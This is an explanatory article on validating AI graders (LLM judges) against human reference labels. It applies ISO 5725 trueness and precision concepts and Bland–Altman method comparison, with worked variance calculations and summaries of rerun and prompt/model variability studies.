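# Validating AI graders against reference labels with ISO 5725 and Bland–Altman analysis

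## AI graders, reference labels and the two parts of accuracy

An AI grader is a language model that scores answers under a fixed prompt, a fixed rubric (the written marking criteria) and fixed settings. The answers may come from students or from other language models, and much of the literature calls the grader an "LLM judge" or an "autograder". To justify the grades, developers and exam boards usually compare them with reference labels, often called gold labels, which are scores that one or more people, preferably experts, have given to the same answers. This is similar to checking a measuring instrument, for which measurement science has two well-developed tools. One is the international standard ISO 5725, which splits accuracy into trueness and precision. The other is a method for analysing the differences between two sets of measurements, which the statisticians Martin Bland and Douglas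 Altman developed in the 1980s. How much either tool can establish about an AI grader depends on what a reference label represents.

### What an AI grader takes in and returns

An AI grader receives an answer and something to judge it by. Many graders also receive the question, a model answer or a few marked examples. Some return a number, such as 14 out of 20 for an essay, and others return a single pass or fail. Still others return a checklist with a verdict on each of perhaps a dozen criteria, and a program then adds up the verdicts.

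Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, a method for generating rubrics automatically, write out the arithmetic of the checklist. Each criterion $c_k$ has a weight $w_k$, and the grader returns $v(c_k, y) = 1$ if answer $y$ meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. The score is

$$s(y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k \, v(c_k, y)}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

Their weights are 5 for a critical criterion, 3 for a major one and 1 for a minor one. With one criterion of each kind, an answer that misses only the major one scores 6/9, or 0.67. Some rubrics also give negative weights to errors, which lower the numerator but don't change the denominator. The model receives one criterion at a time, without the question, because they assume each criterion makes sense by itself.

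Details like that last one matter because they help determine the grade. A grader configuration is a specific combination of model version, prompt wording and settings, and evidence about one configuration may not apply to another. More structure is not always better. RAND, the US research organisation, found that splitting a rubric into separate criteria consistently did worse than giving the model the whole rubric.

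### Who relies on the grades

Much of this grading is done to test language models. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria written by physicians, according to the summary in *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026). Regrading all of that by hand for every new model would be impractical. In several of RAND's tests, the single-rubric grader matched or beat non-expert human graders while using less than a thousandth of the time and money. Tkachenko and colleagues also use rubric scores as rewards in training, so errors in the grades affect what the next model learns.

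In schools, marking errors affect individual students. *Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), a working paper for the English exam regulator Ofqual, describes AI systems that mark scripts outright, check human examiners' marks, or flag unusual answers. Ofqual's rules do not allow AI to be the sole marker of a regulated qualification. A later policy update left Ofqual's regulatory approach unchanged, according to *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a notice from BATOD, a British association of teachers of deaf children.

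Texas began scoring written answers in its school tests by computer in December 2023. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that schools requested 2,758 rescorings of reading answers in spring 2024, 21,620 a year later and 64,489 in spring 2026. Rescoring raised more than 13,300 scores in the latest round, 58% of which computers had originally given. Texas officials say their scoring engine is not generative AI, so it falls outside the definition of an AI grader used here, but the dispute would look much the same if it were. Schools choose which answers to send back, so the 58% is not an error rate. Humans did all the rescoring, so a raised score shows only that a human gave a higher score than the first scorer, and it is a correction only if the second score is better.

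In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to validate an AI grader against human judgements on a representative sample before relying on its grades. Drawing on research on exam marking, Williamson warns that agreement with human marks does not by itself show that marks are valid, meaning that they reflect the knowledge or skill the exam is supposed to assess.

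### Trueness and precision

Suppose the sample exists and the grader's scores differ from the labels by five points on average. That figure mixes two kinds of error. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), the first part of ISO 5725, defines accuracy as the closeness of a test result to the true value and divides it into trueness and precision.

Trueness is the closeness of the *expectation* of the results to the true value, where the expectation is the average that the method would approach over a very large number of repeats. Its measure is bias, the expectation minus the true value. A lenient grader has positive bias. Precision is the closeness of independent results to each other under stated conditions. It depends only on random error and has nothing to do with the true value. Its usual measure is a standard deviation, so a larger number means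 less precision. If $X$ is the score from one run and $\mu$ the true score of the answer, then

$$X - \mu = \underbrace{(E[X] - \mu)}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{(X - E[X])}_{\text{random error}}$$

"Accuracy" once covered only what ISO now calls "trueness", a term ISO invented because members of some professions, including doctors and lawyers, objected to "bias". In machine learning, "precision" usually means the share of a classifier's positive verdicts that are correct, which is unrelated to precision in ISO's sense.

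An invented example shows how much the two parts of accuracy can differ. Two graders each score the same essay five times, and the essay's agreed value is 70 out of 100. We assume that each grader's average would stay the same over many more runs.

| | Five scores | Mean | Bias | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 75, 76, 75, 74, 75 | 75 | +5 | 0.7 |
| Grader B | 62, 78, 70, 75, 65 | 70 | 0 | 6.7 |

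Grader A is precise but biased, and Grader B is unbiased but imprecise. Their average distance from 70 is almost the same, 5.0 points for A and 5.2 for B, so they would be hard to tell apart in a study that reported only the average error. However, they need different remedies. Averaging 25 runs of Grader B would reduce the standard deviation of its result to about 1.3, but averaging 25 runs of Grader A would still give about 75. Grader A needs correction, which means adjusting its scores afterwards, in this case by subtracting 5.

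Anyone can find Grader B's fault by running it again, but they can find Grader A's bias only by comparing its results with a reference value from another source.

Grader A's error on one essay is also weak evidence of its error on the next. The grader might add five points to every essay. It might instead have a proportional bias, which grows or shrinks with the true score, for example adding ten points to weak essays and none to strong ones. Or the five points might be an item-specific error, which the grader repeats every time it scores this essay but which differs in size or sign on another. ISO 5725 allows for some of this, since it defines accuracy separately at each level of the quantity being measured.

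Precision has no single value because the scatter depends on what may change between repeats. Repeatability is one extreme, the precision found with the same procedure, operator, equipment and location over a short time. For an AI grader, that means running one configuration again on the same answer. Williamson notes that a language model does not necessarily return the same mark each time, so even repeatability is worth measuring. Reproducibility is the other extreme, the precision found when laboratories, operators and equipment all differ. The nearest equivalent for a grader is a change of model version or prompt wording. Grader A's 0.7 is a repeatability figure. If a reworded prompt moved its scores to around 71, they would look very repeatable within each wording but not reproducible across the two.

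ISO 5725 was written for laboratories, so these translations extend it, and nobody seems to have published a full ISO 5725 experiment on an AI grader. The standard covers only methods that give a single value on a continuous scale, which excludes a bare pass or fail. A mark out of 100 comes reasonably close, and so does a checklist total, since the standard lets the single value be calculated from several observations.

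### Four routes to an accepted reference value

The example assumed a true score of 70. In practice, nobody can look up the true score of a real essay or the true value of many physical quantities, so ISO uses an *accepted reference value* instead, which is an agreed value used for comparison. Clause 3.2 of the standard lists four ways to set one.

A theoretical or established value can come from scientific principles. The equivalent in grading is an answer determined by the question itself, as with a multiple-choice question or a sum, but an AI grader is least necessary for such questions.

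A national or international organisation can assign or certify a value based on experimental work, as a metrology institute does for a reference weight. Nothing comparable seems to exist for essays. Exam boards have a "definitive mark", given by the most senior examiner, which slightly resembles an assigned value but is based on seniority, not experiment. Williamson argues that where a range of marks would be legitimate, the definitive mark is not objectively correct, and that comparing other marks with it measures agreement rather than accuracy.

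A scientific or engineering group can also organise collaborative experiments that lead to a consensus value. Some medical reference labels come fairly close to this. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, adapted part of HealthBench to Japanese medicine and built a set of 997 reference verdicts for checking AI graders. Two physicians independently judged whether a model's response met each criterion, and a group of authors that included physicians settled the disagreements. On the 911 items that both physicians judged, they gave the same verdict 75.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For about 220 items, the consensus is therefore one group's decision on a question that two physicians had answered differently. It is debatable whether that amounts to collaborative experimental work in ISO's sense.

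When none of these is available, ISO uses the expectation, "the mean of a specified population of measurements". Averaged human ratings normally belong in this category. Two or three people score each essay, and the study takes the mean. That mean is not derived from theory or certified by an institute, and the raters have not worked towards a consensus. It is an average of measurements made by human grading, the method that the AI grader may replace.

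Specifying a population of human ratings means describing who the raters are, what training they had and which rubric they used. Suppose the teachers of one district would on average give an essay 70, while the examiners of a national board would give it 66. The same grader, with an expected score of 70, has no bias relative to the teachers' average and a bias of +4 relative to the examiners'. A reported bias is therefore incomplete unless the study states whose average it used. The accepted reference value is the mean of the whole population, but a study has ratings from only a few raters, so its labels carry some random error of their own, called label noise.

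### Calibration or method comparison

Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, began from a similar difficulty in medicine. Doctors often cannot directly measure blood pressure, or the volume of blood the heart pumps with each beat, without harming the patient. They use indirect methods instead, and test each new one against the established one because they don't know the true value.

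Bland and Altman set this apart from calibration. In a calibration, someone applies the new method to known quantities and compares the results with the true values, or with measurements by a highly accurate method. In a method comparison neither method is certain to be right. All the study can ask is how far the two differ, and whether the difference is small enough for the new method to replace the old. How small is small enough is a matter of judgement, which they would like researchers to settle in advance. Their own summary of the differences is the limits of agreement, the mean difference plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations, a range that should hold about 95% of them. (In machine learning "calibration" more often refers to whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, which is a different matter.)

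A calibration and a method comparison can produce data that look identical: two columns of numbers, with one row per answer. They differ in how much is known about the reference column. If an AI grader scores five points above the reference on average, a calibration treats the five points as the grader's bias. A method comparison treats them only as a difference between two methods, because the gap alone does not show whether the grader is lenient or the human raters are harsh. Bland and Altman also point out that when the old method is the more variable one, even a perfect new method will not agree with it.

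People who validate a grader against human labels mostly talk as if they were calibrating it. They call the labels gold and count every departure from them as the grader's mistake. ISO 5725 partly supports this, because it allows the mean of a specified population as the accepted reference value when nothing better exists. Bland and Altman's definition of calibration also supports it, since it allows a highly accurate method in place of known values. Reference labels would then not need to be perfect, only much better than the grader under test.

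Human labels on open-ended work often fail to meet that condition, and the studies partly acknowledge this. The AI grader for HealthBench reached a macro-F1 of 0.709 against physicians' verdicts, where macro-F1 averages performance over the "met" and "not met" classes and 1 is perfect. *EvidenceAgentBench* describes this as close to the agreement between one physician and another. A score of 0.709 would be poor as a calibration result, and it seems respectable only relative to how much physicians disagree with each other. Judging the grader that way is a method comparison, which tests whether it can stand in for one more physician.

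The grader's purpose also matters. Williamson distinguishes systems intended to predict human marks from systems intended to improve on them. If a grader only has to predict the average mark that a given body of examiners would award, that average is the target by definition, and a good estimate of it can serve as a known value. But if the grader is supposed to mark better than the examiners, their marks cannot also be the standard of correctness, and a difference of five points from those marks might be an improvement.

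## Estimating an AI grader's bias with an ISO 5725 trueness experiment

Part 4 of ISO 5725, revised in 2020, gives a procedure for estimating bias. Several laboratories each measure the same item several times by the same written method. The estimated bias is the average of all the results minus the accepted reference value. No such experiment on an AI grader has been published, so most of this section describes how the standard could apply to graders. The section assumes at first that each answer has an exact reference value.

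### The error model

The procedure rests on a simple model, which Takeshita, Ikeuchi and Suzuki (2026), in *Statistical Evaluation of Measurement Precision in Linear Dose-Response Relationships via Interlaboratory Studies*, set out before extending it. One result $y$ from one laboratory is

$$y = m + B + e$$

Here $m$ is the general mean, the average over all the laboratories that might use the method. $B$ is one laboratory's departure from that mean and stays the same while the laboratory repeats the measurement, and $e$ is a random error that is new each time. The true value enters the model only when there is a reference value, because $m$ is then the sum of the true value $\mu$ and the method's bias $\delta$.

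An AI grader needs one more term. Let $X_{kij}$ be the score of answer $k$ under configuration $i$ on rerun $j$:

$$X_{kij} = \mu_k + \delta + I_k + C_i + E_{kij}$$

The terms are the true score, the method bias, the item-specific error, the configuration effect and the rerun error. Suppose an essay's true score is 70. The method bias adds 3 points, but all configurations underrate this essay by 2. The prompt wording in use subtracts 1, and this run adds 0.5. The resulting score of 70.5 is close to the true score, but the errors would not cancel on another essay.

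ISO's model does not include the item-specific term because its definition of bias at each level assumes identical items. Every laboratory receives a sample of the same steel or solution, so the method's systematic error on that material is its bias at that level. Studies of AI graders instead average over many different answers, and two essays that both deserve 70 are not samples of the same material. A grader might reliably give one of them 75 and the other 66. An ISO experiment would give a bias of +5 for the first essay and −4 for the second. Each estimate would be correct for its own essay, but neither would help predict the grader's error on the next one.

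With a single essay, the experiment can estimate only the sum $\delta + I_k$. To separate the two terms, the experimenter needs several answers at each level, and $\delta$ is then an average over the kind of answer sampled.

Averaging over configurations does not remove an error that most of them make on the same item, and such errors seem to be common. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) collected verdicts from panels of language models that chose between two candidate answers. On items from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions with known answers, the majority of a 17-model panel was wrong 23% of the time.

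### What plays the part of the laboratory

In a chemistry experiment, the written method stays fixed while the building, staff and equipment vary across laboratories. With an AI grader, the experimenter has to decide what counts as the method and what counts as the laboratory. The rubric and the scale clearly belong to the method. Prompt wording, model version and provider could each be treated as part of the laboratory, and this choice affects both what $\delta$ means and how large the spread around it is.

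If the wording varies but the model stays the same, $\delta$ is the bias of one model with one rubric, averaged over wordings. If the model varies, $\delta$ is the bias of grading with that rubric using any suitable model. Two providers hosting the same open-weight model are most like two real laboratories, because they follow the same procedure on different equipment, but an experiment limited to them would cover only a small part of the possible variation.

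The spread can differ greatly between these choices. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, divided up the variance of the average score on part of a safety benchmark, AILuminate. The choice among three grading models accounted for 43.8%, their disagreements over particular items for another 16.7%, and prompt wording by itself for less than 0.5%. Wording also affected some models differently from others, which added 12.4%. An experiment that varied only the model would have found a large between-laboratory variance there. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, two grading models differed by a steady 0.075 in average faithfulness score (0.898 against 0.823).

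Wording can have a larger effect. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tests how well AI graders judge other models' use of software tools. For one pairing of grader and graded model, replacing a structured rubric with a one-sentence instruction lowered agreement with the correct verdicts by 4.8 to 6.5 percentage points. With a second pairing, the effect differed in size, and on hard queries it also differed in direction.

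It is debatable whether a structured rubric and a one-sentence instruction count as two laboratories or two methods. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial for researchers who use language models as raters, proposes that a paraphrase that changes what the grader judges, for example by adding a criterion, is a different instrument. This rule is sensible but leaves much undecided. For example, Kishore would let the output format vary between equivalent prompts, while Messing requires it to stay fixed.

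Deciding which prompts to treat as equivalent and how to score cut-off responses can matter more than anything else in the design. When Messing had models answer MMLU questions, differences among four prompts explained only 2.7% of the variance in the average score. A fifth prompt didn't tell the models to answer with a letter, and many responses to it were cut off. Treating it as equivalent to the other four and counting the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the share to 70%. These models were answering questions rather than grading, but a grader with a badly specified output format could fail in the same way.

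The ISO model also treats laboratories as a random sample of all those that might use the method. Prompt wordings fit this assumption fairly well, because anyone can write a dozen equivalent ones and pick at random. Models fit it less well, and Messing treats them as fixed, arguing that researchers choose grading models deliberately and rarely want to generalise to a population of models. Kishore accepts either treatment if the researcher states which one applies, but warns that models trained on overlapping data can share blind spots. Eight models may therefore provide less independent evidence than eight laboratories.

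### The bias estimate and its standard error

Take one answer with reference value $\mu$, and let $p$ configurations grade it $n$ times each. If $\bar{X}$ is the average of all $pn$ scores, the bias estimate is

$$\hat{\delta} = \bar{X} - \mu$$

Putting the model into this expression gives

$$\hat{\delta} = \delta + I_k + \frac{1}{p}\sum_i C_i + \frac{1}{pn}\sum_i\sum_j E_{kij}$$

The first two terms are constant for this answer. The other two are noise. An average of $p$ independent configuration effects has variance $\sigma_C^2/p$, and an average of $pn$ independent rerun errors has variance $\sigma_E^2/(pn)$. Adding the two and taking the square root gives the standard error:

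$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_E^2/n}{p}}$$

The number of reruns divides only the rerun variance, whereas the number of configurations divides everything.

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.5 points for configuration effects and 0.3 points for rerun errors. With 8 configurations and 5 reruns of each, the standard error of the bias estimate is $\sqrt{(0.25 + 0.09/5)/8}$, or 0.183 points. Increasing the reruns to 100 per configuration lowers it only to 0.177. More reruns cannot bring it below $0.5/\sqrt{8}$, which is 0.177 to three decimals.

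| Configurations | Reruns of each | Total gradings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 5 | 40 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 100 | 800 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 2 | 40 | 0.12 |
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 0.09 |

Forty gradings can thus give a standard error of 0.50 or 0.09, depending on how the experimenter spreads them. The last design has no repeats, so it can't separate rerun error from configuration effects. To estimate the grader's repeatability as well, the experimenter needs at least two runs of each configuration.

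You can estimate the standard error without knowing the two standard deviations beforehand, by averaging the reruns within each configuration, taking the standard deviation of those $p$ averages, and dividing it by $\sqrt{p}$. With only eight configurations, a 95% interval should then extend 2.36 standard errors each way instead of the usual 1.96. If the estimated bias were +0.4 and the standard error 0.183, the interval would run from −0.03 to +0.83, so even 40 gradings would not quite establish that the method is lenient on this answer.

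Real graders seem to follow the same pattern. On the safety benchmark, Messing projected that three prompts and three grading models, run once each, would cut the standard error of the average score by 49% with nine times as many runs as a single configuration. Five prompts, three models and eight reruns would take 120 times as many runs and gain only another 5%. Kishore's simulation gives a similar result, with one run of each of three models ranking answers better than five runs of one model. However, Kishore chose the variances in the simulation, so the result illustrates the arithmetic and is not evidence about real graders.

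Most validation studies have many answers and one configuration. With $q$ answers the squared standard error of the average bias becomes

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{\sigma_I^2}{q} + \frac{\sigma_C^2}{p} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{npq}$$

A further term, for configurations that disagree about particular answers, shrinks as either $p$ or $q$ grows. With $p = 1$, the middle term stays at 0.25 in this example, however many answers the study has. A confidence interval calculated only from the scatter among answers omits the middle term, so as answers are added it narrows around the bias of one configuration.

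Messing demonstrated this with matches from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The target was the average result over three grading models and five prompts. Intervals from a single model and prompt should have contained the target 95% of the time. They came reasonably close with 100 matches, but with 2,000 matches they contained it only 78% of the time.

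### Method bias and laboratory bias

ISO distinguishes two kinds of bias that someone running such a study could confuse. The bias of the measurement method is the expected result over all laboratories using the method, minus the accepted reference value. Laboratory bias is the expected result from one particular laboratory, minus the same reference value. Here, method bias is $\delta$, and the laboratory bias of configuration $i$ is $\delta + C_i$, plus the item-specific error if the experiment uses a single answer.

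Testing one frozen configuration, with a fixed model version, prompt and settings, yields only a laboratory bias. Suppose that bias is +0.8, averaged over enough answers for item-specific errors to cancel. If configuration effects have a standard deviation of 0.5, the method bias could plausibly lie between about −0.2 and +1.8. The method itself might therefore be unbiased, or it might be much more lenient than the configuration tested.

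Reruns do give a more precise estimate of the frozen configuration's own bias on one answer. The configuration effect is part of that bias, so the standard error is $\sigma_E/\sqrt{n}$, which falls from 0.13 with 5 reruns to 0.03 with 100. Similarly, if we only wanted to draw conclusions about the eight configurations in the earlier example, the standard error of their average bias would be 0.05 instead of 0.18.

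A school that buys one grader and keeps it unchanged needs to know that grader's laboratory bias. A benchmark publisher that releases a rubric for developers to use with any grading model needs to know the method bias. A paper that tests one configuration and concludes that "AI grading is lenient" has reported a laboratory bias as if it were the method bias.

ISO also considers an estimate of laboratory bias valid only at the time of the experiment and at the levels investigated, and further regular testing is necessary to show that the bias has not changed. The time limit matters even for a frozen configuration because, as Kishore points out, companies update proprietary models without notice, so the grader can change while the prompt file stays the same. Storing an open-weight model removes that cause of drift.

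Even if the model never changes, a grader's bias on essays worth between 50 and 70 is weak evidence of its bias on an essay worth 90. Takeshita and colleagues extend the ISO model to let laboratories differ in slope as well as in baseline. In data from five laboratories that analysed fluid from rats' lungs, both slope and baseline differed for one enzyme, but only the baseline differences were statistically significant for total protein. Grader configurations could likewise differ in proportional bias as well as in overall leniency, and an experiment at a single level cannot distinguish the two.

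### Does AI grading meet the standard's conditions?

The 2020 trueness standard still requires a continuous scale, and short scales fit that requirement poorly. On a scale from 0 to 5, an answer that deserves 5 cannot receive 6, so any error lowers its score. The bias at that level therefore cannot be positive, even if the grader is lenient elsewhere.

The requirement excludes pass/fail verdicts, so they need other methods. *A model and method for analyzing the precision of binary measurement methods* (2020) provides a statistical model for their precision. For the reference labels, ISO 33406:2024 covers reference materials with qualitative properties, and *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (2025) discusses that standard in connection with classifiers.

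The method must also be standardised, and every measurement must follow it. A stored file containing an AI grader's prompt, rubric and settings is more exact than the instructions most human examiners receive, but it describes the whole method only if it also identifies the model version and that version remains available. An experiment that uses prompt wordings as its laboratories also needs a written rule for which wordings count.

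Next, a reference value must be obtainable. ISO's examples are a reference material, a measurement standard, another suitable measurement method, and a prepared known sample. Human ratings are another measurement method, but they may not be a suitable one, as Bland and Altman's distinction between calibration and method comparison already suggested. Prepared samples are rare in grading but may be promising. A teacher could take a correct solution and insert three mistakes, each worth a one-mark deduction under the rubric, so that the true score is known in advance. This would work for algebra or grammar, but much less well for the quality of an argument. Inserted mistakes may also be easier to spot than the ones students make.

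The hardest condition to meet is the absence of interference. The standard does not apply if the bias in one property depends on the level of another, as when one chemical element distorts the measurement of a second. An essay has many properties besides the one the rubric is meant to measure, and length is an obvious one that could interfere. Kishore cites earlier studies in which AI graders favoured longer texts, and built such an effect into the simulated data, adding 0.23 points on a scale from 0 to 5 for each standard deviation of extra length. The usual measures of reliability and agreement did not reveal the effect.

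If interference makes the item-specific term $I_k$ rise with answer length, the term is no longer random scatter that cancels over many answers, and the estimated bias depends on how long the sampled answers were. An exam board that measured the bias on 200-word answers could not apply it to 800-word ones. Read strictly, the condition probably excludes most essay grading. An experimenter could partly address this by estimating the bias separately for short and long answers, but this works only for interfering properties that someone has identified.

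### The uncertainty of the reference value

Everything so far has treated $\mu$ as exact. The 2020 edition replaced one from 1994, and ISO lists among the main changes the introduction of uncertainties for the accepted reference values. The reason is visible in the bias estimate, which is a difference between two numbers. If the reference value is 0.3 too low, the estimated bias is 0.3 too high, and no amount of grading will reveal it. If $u$ is the standard uncertainty of the reference value, and its error is independent of the grader's, the full standard error is

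$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}^2 + u^2}$$

In chemistry $u$ can be small, because a certified reference material comes with a stated uncertainty and a laboratory can buy a better one. Human labels are less accommodating. In Kishore's simulated data, three raters score 120 responses on the scale from 0 to 5. Differences in the raters' overall severity have a variance of 0.145, and the remaining rating error has a variance of 0.391. The uncertainty of the average label is then

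$$u = \sqrt{\frac{0.145}{3} + \frac{0.391}{3 \times 120}} \approx 0.22$$

This is larger than the 0.18 from the grader's side of the earlier example. Together they give 0.29, and the labels contribute about 60% of the variance. Almost all of $u$ comes from the first term, which depends on the number of raters, so scoring another thousand responses with the same three people would hardly change $u$.

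A study can avoid this uncertainty by defining the true score as the average of only those three people's scores, which makes their severity part of the target and not an error. If the bias estimate is meant to hold relative to examiners in general, the study has to include the uncertainty.

### The nearest published experiments

Several published studies contain parts of a trueness experiment, and *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025) has the most similar layout. It reports the signed difference between model and human scores on student essays for several models, each with three replications. In ISO's terms, these differences are laboratory biases relative to one set of human ratings. They were largest for coherence, particularly with Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.5, which supports estimating bias separately for each criterion, as the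 standard requires.

Messing uses the crossed design that the essay study lacks, varying prompts, grading models and reruns together. But Messing measures only how much scores vary, and says that finding the most accurate grading model would require external labels.

Ba and colleagues' methods come closest to measurement science. They adapt gauge repeatability and reproducibility, a quality-control technique that divides the variation in measurements among the items, the measuring system and repeated measurement. Their statistical model separates the effects of items, grading models and deliberate changes such as swapping the order of two answers. It uses no reference labels and estimates each item's position from the consensus of the grading models. A bias shared by all the grading models would become part of that consensus, so the method can assess precision but not trueness.

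The two traditions also define "reproducibility" differently. As Takeshita and colleagues note, in gauge studies it covers only the variance between laboratories, whereas ISO's reproducibility variance also includes the repeatability variance. If the between-laboratory standard deviation is 0.5 and the repeatability standard deviation is 0.3, reproducibility is 0.5 in a gauge study and 0.58 in an ISO study.

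Combining the parts would take 4,000 AI gradings (eight configurations, five reruns and 100 essays), which requires little computing. It would be harder to get reference scores for the 100 essays from enough raters to make $u$ small. With the variances in Kishore's simulation, reducing $u$ to 0.1 would take about 15 raters, each marking every essay.

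## How much an AI grader's scores vary when the grading is repeated

The standard error of a bias estimate depends on two standard deviations, one for rerun errors and one for configuration effects. The examples so far used assumed values for both. Estimating them requires repeated gradings but no reference labels.

### Estimating the two variances

Suppose that four configurations each grade the same essay three times, with these invented results:

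| Configuration | Three scores | Mean | Sum of squared deviations from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70, 71, 72 | 71 | 2 |
| 2 | 66, 67, 68 | 67 | 2 |
| 3 | 73, 73, 76 | 74 | 6 |
| 4 | 66, 68, 70 | 68 | 8 |

Analysis of variance separates the scatter within the rows from the scatter between them. Takeshita, Morita and Suzuki (2026), in *Bootstrap-Based Estimation and Inference for Measurement Precision under ISO 5725*, give the estimators for a design in which every laboratory repeats the measurement equally often. With $p$ configurations and $n$ reruns of each, the rerun variance is

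$$s_E^2 = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j (X_{ij} - \bar{X}_i)^2}{p(n-1)} = \frac{2+2+6+8}{4 \times 2} = 2.25$$

The repeatability standard deviation is the square root, 1.5 points.

The four row means have a variance of 10. Some of that is rerun error, because an average of three runs still has a third of the rerun variance. Subtracting this part leaves the variance between configurations:

$$s_C^2 = s_{\bar{X}}^2 - \frac{s_E^2}{n} = 10 - 0.75 = 9.25$$

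If the means happen to be closer together than rerun error alone would predict, this estimate is negative, and analysts usually report it as zero. The reproducibility variance is the sum of the two, 11.5, which gives a standard deviation of 3.4 points. (A gauge study, as noted earlier, would give only the 9.25 that name.)

ISO 5725 uses each standard deviation to set a limit on the difference between two results. If single results have standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference between two independent results has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, and about 95% of normally distributed differences fall within 1.96 times that. The limit is therefore $1.96 \times \sqrt{2} = 2.77$ times the standard deviation of single results. Here the repeatability limit is $2.77 \times 1.5 = 4.2$ points and the reproducibility limit is $2.77 \times 3.4 = 9.4$ points. If one configuration gives the essay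 70 and then 76, something has probably changed between the runs, but the same gap between two configurations is within the expected range. The factor of 2.77 assumes roughly normal errors, so it is only a guide when scores are whole marks on a short scale.

Four configurations are too few to estimate reproducibility well. By Takeshita and colleagues' formulas, the between-configuration variance of 9.25 has a standard error of 6.3, and an approximate 95% interval for the reproducibility limit is about 6 to 27 points. In their simulations, resampling the laboratories and then the results within each gave the most reliable intervals. Even those were less reliable when there were very few laboratories or when the between-laboratory variance was much larger than the repeatability variance, and both conditions apply to this example.

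The example uses only one essay, so the 9.25 also combines general differences in leniency with disagreements about this particular essay. Separating the two would require a study with several essays.

### Reruns of one configuration

Of the rerun studies, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) converts most directly into these units. Two small OpenAI models scored two answers to each of 29 questions on a scale from 1 to 10, and the scoring of each answer was repeated 50 times. The rerun standard deviation was about 0.60, which implies a repeatability limit of 1.7 points. A change from 7 on one run to 8 on the next would therefore be within the expected variation between runs. The answers were nearly all good, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4, so the scores had little room to vary upwards. The variation could well be larger for middling work.

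Those runs used a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, or piece of text, and at 0 the model always chooses the most probable one. Even at 0, reruns on commercial services often differ. *MÖVE* tested this by grading 200 items per task ten times with GPT-4o Mini, at temperature 0 and with a fixed random seed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rerun standard deviation for a single item was 0.043 to 0.054, depending on the criterion, so the repeatability limits are about 0.12 to 0.15. The averages over all the items varied much less, with 95% intervals 0.009 to 0.021 wide. Rerun error of this size therefore matters more when grading one student's essay than when averaging hundreds of scores for a benchmark.

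For graders that return categories, researchers usually report agreement between runs instead of a standard deviation. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open-weight models three times each with unchanged prompts and settings. They measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. When the models labelled summaries as factually consistent with their source or not, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. When the models chose the better of two chatbot conversations, alpha was lower, at 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56. Qwen 3, which had the highest alpha, gave the same verdict on all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversation pairs. Alpha depends on the mix of items as well as on rerun error, so these figures cannot be converted into repeatability limits.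 The benchmarks contained no repeated verdicts from the same person, so they do not show whether people would have been more consistent.

Zhu and Zhang (2026) ran the strictest test in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*. They planned to use a language model to judge partly finished solutions to arithmetic problems, but they set pass marks in advance and abandoned the research when the model did not meet them. In the first campaign, the model estimated the probability that each of four partial solutions would reach the right answer. When the grading was repeated, the typical estimate changed by 0.007, within the 0.03 allowed. But the rank order of the four solutions correlated at 0.40 between repeats, below the required 0.90.

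The two results are compatible because in about 84% of the problems the four solutions were either all right or all wrong, which left nothing to rank. The smallest gap between two estimates was typically around $3 \times 10^{-10}$, so changes of 0.007 completely reshuffled these near-ties. This failure therefore mostly reflects the choice of items, and the same grader would have looked good if judged by its repeatability standard deviation.

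The second campaign's failure is harder to dismiss. The model ranked ten candidate solutions in each of 100 requests, and Zhu and Zhang sent the same requests again a day later. Only 78 of the rankings were identical, and the test required 99%. The differences were mostly small, since the top-ranked candidate stayed the same in 95 cases and so did 98.6% of the pairwise orderings overall. None of the information the provider returned with its responses, such as the model name, had changed.

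Follow-up experiments ruled out an overnight change to the model as the main cause of the instability. Rankings agreed 80.5% of the time between sessions on the same day and 80.0% between sessions on different days. All four providers showed the problem, with typical same-day agreement between 74% and 88%. It probably arises because a busy server processes requests in batches, and the batch size slightly alters the arithmetic, which can change the result when two tokens are almost equally likely. On a server that Zhu and Zhang ran themselves, with software designed to prevent this, agreement was 98.7% when the server was quiet and 89.3% when it was handling other requests. This shows that load can cause instability of this size, but not that it did so at the four providers.

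### Changing the prompt or the model

Rerun error is usually the smaller part of the variation. *MÖVE* also had three models from different companies grade the same 200 items per criterion. The standard deviation across the models was 0.100 for faithfulness to the source text and 0.221 for noise sensitivity, a measure of errors in the graded answers. Each score includes its own rerun error, so these values approximate ISO's reproducibility standard deviation, and the corresponding reproducibility limits are about 0.28 and 0.61. On a scale from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.61 means that one model's score for an item is a very poor predictor of another's. The variance between models is about 5 to 17 times the rerun variance. The paper gives this ratio as two to four, which is the ratio of the standard deviations.

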